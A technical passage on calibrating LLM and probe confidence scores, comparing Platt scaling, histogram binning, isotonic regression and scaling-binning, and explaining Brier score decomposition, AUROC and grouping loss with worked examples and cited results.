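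The most direct test of the shape is to fit a step function, either isotonic regression or histogram binning, and compare its Brier score or log loss with Platt scaling's on new answers. In the same example, the Brier score is 0.210 for the step function and 0.244 for Platt scaling. That difference is about six times its standard error with 1,000 test answers but only about twice with 100, and noise in fitting the step function would make it even harder to detect. ECE is a poor choice for this comparison because it can miss the difference altogether.

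Applied to the four kinds of compression, the checks give the following results:

| Cause | Base rate | Compressed outputs | Average output | Unpenalised Platt scaling | Step function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal (AUROC 0.70) | 0.40 | mostly 0.19 to 0.64 | 0.40 | no change | about the same range |
| Missing intercept | 0.42 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18, 0.42, 0.88 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 |
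| Penalty on the slope | 0.50 | 0.445, 0.555 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| Wrong shape | 0.48 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.48 | no change | 0.30, 0.30, 0.70 |

Real data can show more than one problem at a time. In the CVS Health demonstration, the scores were far too high, and temperature scaling could have lowered them only as far as 0.5. Isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 answers, brought the average output on the test questions to 0.49, close to the accuracy of 48%, and cut the ECE from 0.43 to 0.03. But the Brier score after calibration was 0.233, only slightly better than the 0.250 from giving every answer a probability of 0.48. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing shape, so this small gain suggests that most of the remaining uncertainty came from weak scores. The log loss was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 of the constant prediction, probably because a few steps of the fitted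 curve at or near 0 and 1 were wrong.

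## Theory: what histogram binning guarantees and what it costs

Histogram binning can follow a relation of any shape between score and correctness, because it doesn't fit a curve. Each output is the share of correct answers among the calibration answers in one bin. The outputs are noisy because each one is estimated from a small part of the calibration set. Binning can also fail if the scores are bunched together and all the bins have the same width, because most scores then fall into a few bins.

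### Noise in a sample proportion

Suppose a bin holds m calibration answers, and answers with scores in that bin have a true accuracy of q. The observed share of correct answers then has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q) / m)

If a bin has 50 labels and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of that accuracy is 0.07, so an output of 0.50 could easily come from a bin with a true accuracy of 0.42 or 0.58. Twenty such bins need 1,000 labels, and halving the standard error would take 4,000.

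Platt scaling uses all 1,000 labels to fit two parameters. If its curve has the right shape, noise adds a mean squared error of roughly k · q(1 − q) / n to the probabilities, where k is the number of fitted parameters, q is the accuracy and n is the number of labels. The same formula works for k equal-mass bins. For accuracies near 50%, the root-mean-square error is about 0.02 for Platt scaling and 0.07 for 20 bins. The 20 bins would need 10,000 labels to match Platt scaling with 1,000.

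This noise can be mistaken for a signal. If the scores carry no information and half of all answers are correct, every output should be 0.50, but 20 bins of 50 labels each will typically produce outputs from about 0.37 to 0.63. New answers with an output of 0.63 would still be correct only half of the time, but someone who switched to binning because Platt scaling gave every answer 0.50 might think binning had recovered a real difference.

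The standard error formula is unreliable when every answer in a bin is correct. If 50 out of 50 answers are correct, the bin's output is 1 and its estimated error is zero, even though a bin with a true accuracy of 94% would produce this result about 5% of the time. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary incorrect answer to the bin changes the output to 51/52, or about 0.98, and keeps the log loss finite.

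### Bunched and tied scores

If all scores lie between 0.60 and 0.70, ten equal-width bins put every answer in the same bin and return the base rate. Twenty bins allow only two outputs. To see how much this costs, suppose that the scores are spread evenly over that range, and that the true chance of being correct rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9 across it. With unlimited labels, the results are:

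| Mapping | Outputs | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal-width bins | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 20 equal-width bins | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.70 |
| 10 equal-mass bins | 0.14, 0.22, … 0.86 | 0.197 | 0.76 |
| True chance at each score | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.197 | 0.77 |

Equal-width binning can therefore compress probabilities as badly as a poorly fitted curve. In this example, unpenalised Platt scaling would do much better, staying within four percentage points of the true chance at every score. Liu, Pan and colleagues, who used 20 equal-width bins, would have had this problem only if their raw scores were tightly bunched, since even scores spread from 0.2 to 0.6 fill eight of the 20 bins.

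Equal-mass bins avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Applying temperature scaling first, or Platt scaling with a positive slope, therefore doesn't change which examples share a bin. Even if the outputs are squeezed between 0.49 and 0.52, equal-mass binning can spread them out again if their order is informative.

Equal-mass bins also work poorly when many scores are exactly tied, which is common when a probe averages only a few decision trees or an LLM states its confidence in round numbers. Suppose we want ten bins of 100 answers each, but 600 of the 1,000 answers score exactly 0.90, with 200 below and 200 above. Several bin boundaries then fall on 0.90, so all 600 answers end up in the same bin and other bins stay empty.

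In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. They suggest noise as small as 10⁻²⁰, but code needs something larger because double-precision arithmetic would round that away on a score of 0.90. Their guarantee depends on breaking ties, but doing so makes the estimates worse here. It splits the tied scores into six bins, each estimating the same accuracy from 100 labels with a standard error of up to 0.05. A single merged bin of 600 labels would have a standard error of at most 0.02.

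### Empty bins, jumps and reversals

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) advises against empty bins but notes that they can be unavoidable if a model never produces scores in some ranges. Chance can also leave a bin empty. An equal-width bin that receives 1% of all answers is empty in 37% of calibration sets of 100 answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) allows an empty bin to take any value between 0 and 1. This is enough for a proof, but in practice the bin needs a specific value. One can use the base rate or merge the bin with a neighbour. Merging is usually better because it keeps some information from the score.

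At the edge of a bin, a tiny difference in score can cause a large change in the output. In the example with 20 equal-width bins, the true chance of being correct is 0.49 at a score of 0.649 and 0.51 at 0.651, but the outputs are 0.30 and 0.70. Someone who accepts every answer whose output is above 0.6 would accept the second answer, although it is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Noise can also reverse the order of neighbouring bins. If two bins have true accuracies of 0.60 and 0.64 and 50 labels each, the less accurate bin gets the higher output about 30% of the time. Some reversals are real, because accuracy sometimes falls as the score rises. A larger calibration set is the surest way to distinguish these from noise.

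Histogram binning gives all answers in a bin the same output, so their ranking within the bin is lost. In the example with two outputs, this lowers the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.70. To pick the best answers from a long list, it is therefore better to rank them by their raw scores and use the binned values only as probabilities.

### How many bins to use

More bins preserve more of the differences between answers but leave fewer labels for each estimate. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, measure both effects with one quantity, the mean squared difference between an answer's output h(s) and the true chance of correctness at its raw score s. It splits exactly into two parts:

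E[(h(s) − E[C | h(s)])²] + E[(E[C | h(s)] − E[C | s])²]

The first part measures poor calibration, and the second measures the information lost by giving different scores the same output. For B equal-mass bins and n labels, Sun and colleagues prove that the first part is at most of order B/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and the second is at most of order 1/B². The sum of the two bounds is smallest when B grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and it then shrinks as n^(−2/3). The number of bins should therefore only about double when the number of labels grows eightfold.

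The theory doesn't supply the constant, which depends on the data. For the example with scores between 0.60 and 0.70, the best number of equal-mass bins is about 0.8 · n^(1/3). The table gives approximate typical errors in the probabilities. These include noise and lost information for the bins, and noise and the imperfect shape of the curve for unpenalised Platt scaling.

| Labels | Best number of bins | Error with that number | Error with 20 bins | Error with Platt scaling |
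|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.106 | 0.199 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.016 |

The shape Platt scaling assumes is only slightly wrong here, so binning needs roughly 36,000 labels to become more accurate. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 0.90 and 0.95, the shape is badly wrong, and the typical error of Platt scaling is about 0.18 however many labels there are. Using one bin per score reduces the typical error to 0.08 with only 100 labels. The choice between the two methods therefore depends much more on the shape of the relation than on any general rule about sample size.

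The n^(1/3) rule assumes that scores are continuous, that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and that accuracy does not change sharply over a range that contains few answers. Without the last condition, the bound on lost information is only of order 1/B, and the same balancing gives a number of bins proportional to √n. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, however, the total error changed slowly around its minimum, so the exact number of bins matters little.

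Gupta and Ramdas recommend similar or smaller numbers: five bins for 1,000 labels, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. They chose these as a reasonable compromise between using more bins and limiting the largest error that any bin is likely to have.

### The distribution-free guarantee

That largest error has a bound that holds for any relation between score and correctness. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. For a bin with m labels and any margin ε,

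P(|observed share − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

With B bins, the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most B times as large. Setting that total equal to a chosen failure probability α and solving for ε gives the guarantee of Gupta and Ramdas for equal-mass binning. With probability at least 1 − α, every output differs from the true accuracy of the answers that receive it by at most

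ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The 1 appears because their version discards the labels of the answers that mark the bin boundaries. For the original method, which keeps those labels, the bound is larger by 1/⌊n/B⌋. With 2,900 labels, ten bins and α = 0.1, the original method has an ε just below 0.1.

For 1,000 labels and 20 bins, ε is 0.25, much larger than the standard error of 0.07. Most of the difference comes from requiring all 20 bins to be accurate at once. If every bin has an accuracy of 50%, the largest of the 20 errors exceeds 0.20 in one calibration set out of ten, so the bound isn't very loose.

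The proof is difficult because equal-mass binning uses the calibration answers twice, first to place the boundaries and then to estimate the shares. Earlier proofs avoided this by splitting the calibration set. Gupta and Ramdas show that the split is unnecessary because, once the boundaries are known, the answers between two of them behave like independent draws from that interval. With ten bins, guaranteeing with 90% probability that the error for a randomly chosen new answer is at most 0.1 required about 17,500 labels under the earlier analysis and requires 1,500 under theirs.

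### Why continuous outputs can't have this guarantee

Platt scaling and temperature scaling normally map different scores to different probabilities, so they are calibrated only if each probability equals the accuracy of answers with exactly that score. But if no two answers have the same score, the calibration set contains at most one label for estimating the accuracy at any score.

Two cases look the same in a finite calibration set. In the first, every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. In the second, the exact score determines whether an answer is correct, but the correct and incorrect scores are so finely mixed that the labels look random. A mapping with outputs close to 0.5 is nearly perfect in the first case and wrong by about 0.5 for every answer in the second. Histogram binning works in both cases because half of the answers in each bin are correct.

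Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a formal version of this idea in *Distribution-free binary classification*. Suppose a method reports an interval that contains the true accuracy at a given score with probability 1 − α, whatever the data. For some data, the average width of that interval must be at least 0.5 − α. A calibration guarantee of ±ε would give an interval of width 2ε, so with α = 0.1, ε can't be below 0.2 even with unlimited labels. Binning avoids this limit because it has finitely many outputs, each of which applies to many answers.

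The second world is implausible for a probe because its accuracy probably changes gradually with its score, but nobody can verify that from the calibration set alone.

### What a guarantee of calibration leaves out

A calibration guarantee doesn't ensure that the probabilities are useful, as the constant 50% rain forecast showed. With 150 labels and a single bin, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability, but every answer gets the same probability. Feng and colleagues also describe a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who announces 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the other days, the forecaster says 49% when the true chance is 51%, and 51% when it is 49%. For any decision, acting on these forecasts is at least as good as acting on the constant 50%.

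The guarantee also applies only on average over the answers in a bin. *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) gives the example of a geography question and a medical question that both receive a raw confidence of 0.7 but need different corrections. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) addresses this by fitting separate equal-mass bins for different groups of questions and answers. This needs many labels, since ten groups with ten bins each require 5,000 to have 50 per bin.

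New answers must also come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. If only the base rate changes, multiplying the odds of every output by the ratio of the new base odds to the old ones corrects for the change. This works as long as the distribution of scores stays the same among correct answers and among incorrect answers. Sun and colleagues simulated a drop in the base rate from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 labels from before the change and 100 from after it. The old bins had a mean squared error of 0.019, and new bins fitted to the 100 labels had an error of 0.051. Correcting the old bins with a base rate estimated from the new labels reduced the error to 0.003.

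### Measuring the calibration of a continuous mapping

When researchers use binning to measure calibration, they can underestimate the error, because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for any set of bins and any continuous one-to-one mapping from scores to probabilities, there are data for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

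They tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. For ImageNet, they took a classifier with 64.3% accuracy, fitted Platt scaling on 20,000 images, chose equal-mass bins using another 5,000, and measured calibration on 25,000 more. The calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

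Noise has the opposite effect and can also make the measured error rise with the number of bins. If 100 test answers with perfectly calibrated probabilities near 0.5 are divided equally among ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.12. The gap of 0.135 that Mishra and colleagues measured on 100 statements after Platt scaling may therefore be largely noise, depending on the bins they used. For squared calibration error, an estimate of the noise, ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(m − 1), can be subtracted from each bin's squared gap, where ŷ is the bin's observed accuracy and m is its number of test answers. Kumar and colleagues show that this reduces the number of test labels needed from order B to order √B.

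The correction doesn't remove the cancellation inside bins. Histogram binning avoids that cancellation because it outputs only a few values, so we can compare each value directly with the accuracy of the test answers that received it.

Testing for miscalibration allows much finer bins than fitting a mapping does. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives the largest number of bins at which a test still detects an error of a given size with a chosen reliability. In one example, with 5,000 observations and an error that oscillates 50 times across the range, the limit is 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the sample size, because a test combines all the bins into one decision and doesn't require the accurate estimate in each bin that a mapping does. The rule applies to forecasts of a continuous quantity, so it can't be used directly for the probability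 that an LLM's answer is correct.

### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called scaling-binning, which splits the calibration set into three parts. The method fits a smooth curve, such as Platt's, to the first part, then uses the curve's outputs on the second part to set the boundaries of equal-mass bins. It sorts the answers in the third part into these bins and, for each bin, outputs the average of the curve's values for those answers rather than the average of their labels.

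Averaging the curve's values instead of the labels reduces noise because the values vary much less. In the example with scores between 0.60 and 0.70, the true probabilities within one of ten equal-mass bins span 0.08 and have a standard deviation of 0.02, while the labels have a standard deviation of up to 0.5. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, reaching a calibration error of ε with B bins requires B/ε² labels for histogram binning and 1/ε² + B for scaling-binning. A scaling method whose curve fits requires 1/ε². For 20 bins and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 8,000 labels for histogram binning, 420 for scaling-binning and 400 for the scaling method. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labels and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

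Scaling-binning uses the labels only to fit the curve, so it can't undo compression caused by a curve of the wrong shape. In the example where Platt scaling gives 0.50 and 0.51 to groups with true accuracies of 0.30 and 0.70, averaging the curve's values leaves both groups near 0.50. The method's squared calibration error is guaranteed to be at most about twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε², but this bound is of little use if no curve in the family fits.

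### Objections, rivals and replies

Many statisticians dislike binning because it replaces a gradual relation with steps whose positions are partly arbitrary. It also estimates each bin separately, although neighbouring bins usually have similar accuracies. Liu, Brahma and Henao object that replacing all values in a bin with their mean can lose fine-grained information and that someone has to choose the bin size. They use isotonic regression instead and can interpolate between its steps.

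Isotonic regression is a strong alternative to histogram binning if accuracy never falls as the score rises. For smooth relations, its squared error shrinks as n^(−2/3), the same rate as for binning with the best number of bins, and it doesn't require choosing that number. But some of its steps may be based on only a few labels, especially at the ends, where outputs of exactly 0 or 1 are common. Equal-mass binning prevents this by fixing the number of labels per bin. Interpolation produces a continuous range of outputs, which rules out a distribution-free guarantee of small error for each output.

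Splines offer a smoother alternative. A spline consists of several polynomial pieces joined without a visible break, and one can fit it to the log-odds much like Platt's line. With five parameters and 1,000 labels, the noise formula gives a typical error of about 0.035, halfway between Platt scaling and ten bins. A spline can follow many shapes that a logistic curve can't, but it can behave erratically at the ends of the range, and an unconstrained spline may fall where accuracy actually rises. The user also has to choose where to make the curve flexible enough to follow sharp changes in accuracy.

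The outputs of histogram binning are easy to check. An output of 0.74 can mean that 37 of 50 answers in the same bin were correct, and those two numbers are enough to calculate a confidence interval. Stepped outputs also do little harm if the user only needs a few categories, such as accept, review or reject, and sets the bin boundaries to match.

A different reply is that calibration at every exact output is too strict a standard. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose to measure calibration over intervals of outputs instead. Their cutoff calibration error is

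sup over intervals I of |E[(C − p) · 1{p ∈ I}]|

The cutoff error is the largest total gap between outcomes and probabilities within any interval of outputs, with each answer weighted by its share of the data. Unlike the true ECE of a continuous mapping, it can be estimated reliably from a finite sample. If someone acts whenever the probability exceeds a threshold, their expected loss is higher than under the best non-decreasing remapping of the probabilities by at most twice the cutoff error.

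Cutoff error doesn't depend on a choice of bins. In the example with scores of 0, 0.90 and 0.95, the ECE of Platt scaling changed greatly with the number of bins. Its cutoff error there is 0.09, because one interval contains only the group with output 0.498 and accuracy 0.30. Isotonic regression also has a guarantee on cutoff error that holds for any data. Platt scaling still has none, since Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which its cutoff error stays large no matter how many labels there are.

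## Theory: how good ranking and good calibration are related

Estimation, measured by AUROC, is telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and calibration, measured by ECE, is giving probabilities that match how often the answers are correct. A probe can be good at one and bad at the other, although Liu and colleagues argue that better estimation brings better calibration. How good the estimation is limits how low the Brier score and log loss can go after calibration.

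### How a mapping affects the ranking

A strictly increasing mapping keeps the answers in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged even if it compresses the scores severely. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. The events' true chances q are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a forecaster states 3/8 + q/4 instead of q. All the forecasts lie between 0.375 and 0.625, but their AUROC is 0.833, the same as for q.

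Histogram binning gives all answers in a bin the same probability. AUROC counts a tie as half a point, so each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the bin loses half a point if it was in the right order and gains half a point if it was in the wrong order. When accuracy rises with the score, most of these pairs were in the right order, so binning tends to lower AUROC on new answers.

Calibration can raise or lower AUROC on the calibration set. The ten answers in the first worked example have an AUROC of 0.84. Equal-mass binning lowers it to 0.82, while equal-width binning raises it to 0.86 and isotonic regression raises it to 0.90. Isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the data it was fitted to, because it merges answers only where the observed accuracy falls as the score rises. Much of that gain comes from fitting noise in the labels and won't carry over to new answers.

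### Splitting the Brier score

Write p for the stated probability, C for the outcome and π for the base rate, and let r be the true share of correct answers among those that receive p. The error p − C is the sum of p − r and r − C. Squaring it produces a cross term, 2(p − r)(r − C). Among answers with the same p, the first factor is constant and the second averages zero, so the cross term vanishes:

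E[(p − C)²] = E[(p − r)²] + E[(r − C)²]

In a group with accuracy r, the outcome has variance r(1 − r). The average of r over all answers is π, so the last term equals π(1 − π) − E[(r − π)²]. This gives

Brier score = π(1 − π) − E[(r − π)²] + E[(p − r)²]

or, in words, uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a predictor that always states the base rate, and it doesn't depend on the probe. Resolution is high when the probe separates the answers into groups whose accuracies lie far from the base rate. The calibration error in this formula is an average squared gap, whereas ECE averages the absolute gap.

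Perfect calibration removes the last term and leaves uncertainty minus resolution, which statisticians call the refinement loss. According to *Classifier Calibration*, DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that every proper scoring rule splits into calibration and refinement. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, as with the Brier score and log loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes calibration error as the amount by which the best possible post-processing mapping lowers the loss, and refinement error as the loss that remains.

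### Comparing two probes

Suppose half of all answers are correct. Probe A assigns every answer a probability of 0.5. Probe B sorts the answers into two equal groups, but assigns 0.35 to the group where 20% are correct and 0.65 to the group where 80% are correct.

The higher group contains 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the correct one is in the higher group and the incorrect one in the lower group with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two are in the same group with probability 0.32. These ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

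| | ECE | AUROC | Uncertainty | Resolution | Squared calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probe B | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |
| Probe B, calibrated | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |

Probe A has the lower ECE, but Probe B has the lower Brier score even before calibration. Mapping Probe B's scores of 0.35 to 0.20 and 0.65 to 0.80 lowers its Brier score further. No mapping can improve Probe A, because Probe A gives every answer the same score. A more informative score therefore lowers the best loss that calibration can reach, but does not necessarily lower ECE.

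This also happens with real models. Ferrer and Ramos (*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, 2024) used GPT-2, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of texts, once with four examples in the prompt and once with none. They report the model's log loss divided by that of a predictor that always states the base rates, so a value above 1 means the model did worse than that predictor.

| | ECE before | Relative log loss before | ECE after | Relative log loss after |
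|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four examples | 0.348 | 1.073 | 0.022 | 0.404 |
| GPT-2, no examples | 0.273 | 0.917 | 0.015 | 0.495 |

Before calibration, the version with four examples has higher log loss and higher ECE than the other version. After calibration, its log loss is clearly lower than the other's, although its ECE is still slightly higher. Anyone who chose between them by either measure before calibration would have rejected the more informative version. These probabilities are about sentiment rather than whether an answer is correct, but the arithmetic is the same.

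### Why AUROC doesn't settle the best loss

It is tempting to conclude that the probe with the higher AUROC will always have the lower loss once both are calibrated. A counterexample is Probe C, which is perfectly calibrated and states probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its base rate is also 50%. The probabilities have density 2q among correct answers and 2(1 − q) among incorrect ones, so

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2q · (2q − q²) dq = 5/6 ≈ 0.833

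Brier score = ∫₀¹ q(1 − q) dq = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

Probe C ranks answers better than Probe B, but its Brier score is worse than the 0.160 that Probe B reaches after calibration.

AUROC and resolution measure different things. Probe B leaves 32% of the pairs tied, which lowers its AUROC. Resolution depends on how far the probabilities are from the base rate. Probe B gives every answer a probability 0.3 away from the base rate, while Probe C gives many answers probabilities close to 0.5, so resolution is 0.090 for Probe B and 0.083 for Probe C.

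Which probe is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose someone uses an answer only if its stated probability exceeds a threshold t, and the penalty is 2t for using an incorrect answer and 2(1 − t) for rejecting a correct one. An incorrect answer with stated probability p incurs a penalty only at thresholds below p, so its average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is ∫₀ᵖ 2t dt = p². By the same reasoning, the average penalty for a correct answer is (1 − p)². The Brier score is therefore the average penalty with all thresholds weighted equally.

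Calibrated Probe B has a lower loss than Probe C for thresholds between about 0.28 and 0.72, and Probe C has the lower loss outside that range. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, Probe C selects a tenth of the answers, 95% of which are correct, while Probe B selects none because its probabilities never exceed 0.80. Probe C is therefore the better choice for a strict filter, despite its worse Brier score.

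Log loss averages the same costs but gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The two probes have almost equal log loss, 0.5004 for Probe B and 0.5000 for Probe C, so Probe C is now slightly better.

Feng and colleagues measure such differences with the informativeness gap. This is the largest advantage in expected payoff that one predictor has over another in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that, for each action, the two outcomes differ by at most 1. For calibrated predictors it equals

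2 · max over t of [S₁(t) − S₂(t)]

where S(t) is the average of max(t − p, 0) over the predictor's probabilities. The gap of calibrated Probe B over Probe A is 0.30, and the gap in the other direction is zero, so Probe B is at least as good for every decision. Between Probes B and C, the gap is 0.05 in favour of B and 0.04 in favour of C. Neither is more informative in general, and no single number can rank them for every user.

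AUROC is a safe guide to which of two calibrated predictors is better when one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers above each cut-off against the share of incorrect answers above it. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated predictors cross exactly as often as their curves of loss against threshold. If the ROC curves never cross, the predictor with the higher one therefore has lower loss at every threshold and a lower value of every proper loss. The ROC curves of Probes B and C cross twice, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

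If the scores follow the equal-variance normal model, ROC curves for different values of d don't cross, so a higher AUROC means a lower best loss at the same base rate. In general, it is safer to calibrate each probe and compare their losses on new answers.

### Proper scoring rules or ECE

Ferrer and Ramos argue that researchers shouldn't use calibration metrics to judge the quality of probabilities. ECE measures only one aspect of quality, so researchers usually report it with accuracy or AUROC. If one system has better ECE and another has better AUROC, the two numbers don't determine which system to use. A proper scoring rule combines both aspects in one number, which corresponds to the loss from decisions made with the probabilities.

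Their experiments with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, include such a conflict. A calibrated ResNet-20 network had an ECE of 0.008 and a relative log loss of 0.101. An uncalibrated RepVGG network had a higher ECE, 0.032, but a lower relative log loss, 0.092. Choosing by ECE would have selected the ResNet-20 network, even though calibration then lowered the RepVGG network's loss further, to 0.074.

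ECE can also seem moderate when a system is severely miscalibrated. Ferrer and Ramos measured an ECE of 0.086 for one speech system, but its relative log loss was 1.966, about twice as bad as always stating the base rates. Calibration reduced the relative log loss to 0.008, so nearly all of the loss came from miscalibration.

Noise in the bins also distorts ECE. When Ferrer and Ramos simulated 400 examples with perfectly calibrated probabilities, ECE was still slightly above zero. Correcting those probabilities with histogram binning, fitted by cross-validation, made them worse. The absolute gap in ECE also isn't the calibration term of any proper scoring rule, so a given reduction in ECE doesn't correspond to a fixed reduction in loss.

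For diagnosis, they propose a measure called calibration loss. The developer fits a calibration mapping on separate data or by cross-validation, then subtracts the loss after calibration from the loss before it. For Probe B and the Brier score, the result is 0.1825 − 0.16 = 0.0225, or 12% of the original loss. The result depends on the mapping. In a simulation with ten classes and wrong base rates, temperature scaling understated the problem because it has no intercept. A small calibration loss may therefore mean that the probabilities are well calibrated or that the mapping is unsuitable.

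The argument for proper scoring rules leaves open which one to use, and the choice matters when probabilities are too extreme. Compare three versions of Probe B that make the same split into groups with 20% and 80% correct answers:

| Stated probabilities | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.1825 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.1825 | 0.64 |
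| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.1961 | 0.93 |

The first two versions tie on everything except log loss. With a threshold of 0.9, the under-confident version selects no answers, while the overconfident one selects a group in which a fifth of the answers are wrong, which is worse than rejecting everything. The most extreme version still has a better Brier score than Probe A, but its log loss is worse than Probe A's 0.69. Ferrer and Ramos recommend log loss by default, particularly for high-stakes uses, because the Brier score gives little weight to errors at the extremes. If the user knows how bad each outcome of the decision would be, a measure based on that is better than either score.

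Ferrer and Ramos are persuasive about choosing between systems, but calibration metrics still have some role once a system is finished, which they deny. A person who reads "90%" and can't recalibrate the system needs to know how often such answers are correct. They can learn this from a reliability diagram built from enough answers, but not from the overall log loss.

### What calibration can't add

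Even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't show how answers with the same score differ. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to everyone in a group. Everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, while only 20% of the other half does.

They call the resulting loss the **grouping loss**. Write q for the chance of correctness given everything known about the question and answer. The refinement loss then splits once more:

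Brier score = E[(p − r)²] + E[(r − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The terms are calibration error, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Suppose the 80% group of Probe B consists of equal numbers of history questions, all answered correctly, and medical questions, 60% of which are answered correctly. In the lower group, suppose every question has the same probability of being answered correctly. The grouping loss is then ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, and the remaining 0.14 of the calibrated Brier score is irreducible. A probe that distinguished the two subjects would reach a Brier score of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.85, which no mapping of the existing scores can achieve.

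A strictly increasing mapping leaves the grouping loss unchanged. A mapping that merges scores with different accuracies raises it by the variance of those accuracies within each merged group. If the scores are already calibrated, sorting them into N equal-width bins adds at most 1/(4N²), which is below 0.001 for 20 bins. The increase can be much larger if the scores are bunched together and not calibrated. In the earlier example, where scores lie between 0.60 and 0.70 and all answers fall into one bin, the whole rise in the Brier score comes from grouping loss.

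Grouping loss is hard to measure because q is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower limit by using a decision tree to split examples with similar scores according to the network's internal activations. They build the tree on half of the data, compare the accuracies of its regions on the other half, and subtract the effects of noise and binning. This method doesn't detect variation within a region.

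They applied this method to BART, a language model that judged whether questions belonged to a stated topic. On topics from its training data, they found no grouping loss. On new topics, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.091 to below 0.001, but the estimated grouping loss stayed at 0.015. Image classifiers also had more grouping loss on unusual pictures, such as paintings and toys, than on ordinary photographs. A probe may therefore look well calibrated on a new kind of question while its probabilities are systematically too high for some of those questions and too low for others.

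Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found this problem in confidence scores for LLM answers. They asked about people's birth dates, companies' founders and songs' composers, with roughly 10,000 questions of each type. One of their scores came from SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree. For Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates, the scores were close to calibrated overall and satisfactory for American and French people, but they were very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

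The estimated grouping loss for those birth dates was only about 0.001 on the usual Brier scale. Grouping loss is an average over all questions, so a low value doesn't rule out severe errors for some groups or unfair treatment of a minority.

To reduce the problem, Chen and colleagues divided the questions into eight groups, using a decision tree on the LLM's top-layer activations, and fitted a separate isotonic regression in each group. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B on composers, again with SelfCheckGPT scores. The values are half those Chen and colleagues report, because they sum the squared errors for both outcomes.

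| | Brier score | Calibration error | Estimated grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.293 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| One isotonic regression | 0.170 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| One per group | 0.135 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

A single isotonic regression removed almost all the calibration error, but the estimated grouping loss rose. Merging scores can increase grouping loss, but the estimate is only a lower bound and may have risen without the true loss rising. Separate regressions lowered the Brier score by another 0.035, although the measured calibration error was slightly higher than with a single regression.

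The improvement came from the activations, which gave the tree information that the original scores did not contain. In effect, Chen and colleagues built a better estimator and calibrated it at the same time. The gain depended on the task. For LLaMA-7B's answers about founders, the Brier score fell only from 0.119 to 0.116, and the method had no advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue.

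## Experiments on generated code: when Platt scaling gives every answer the base rate

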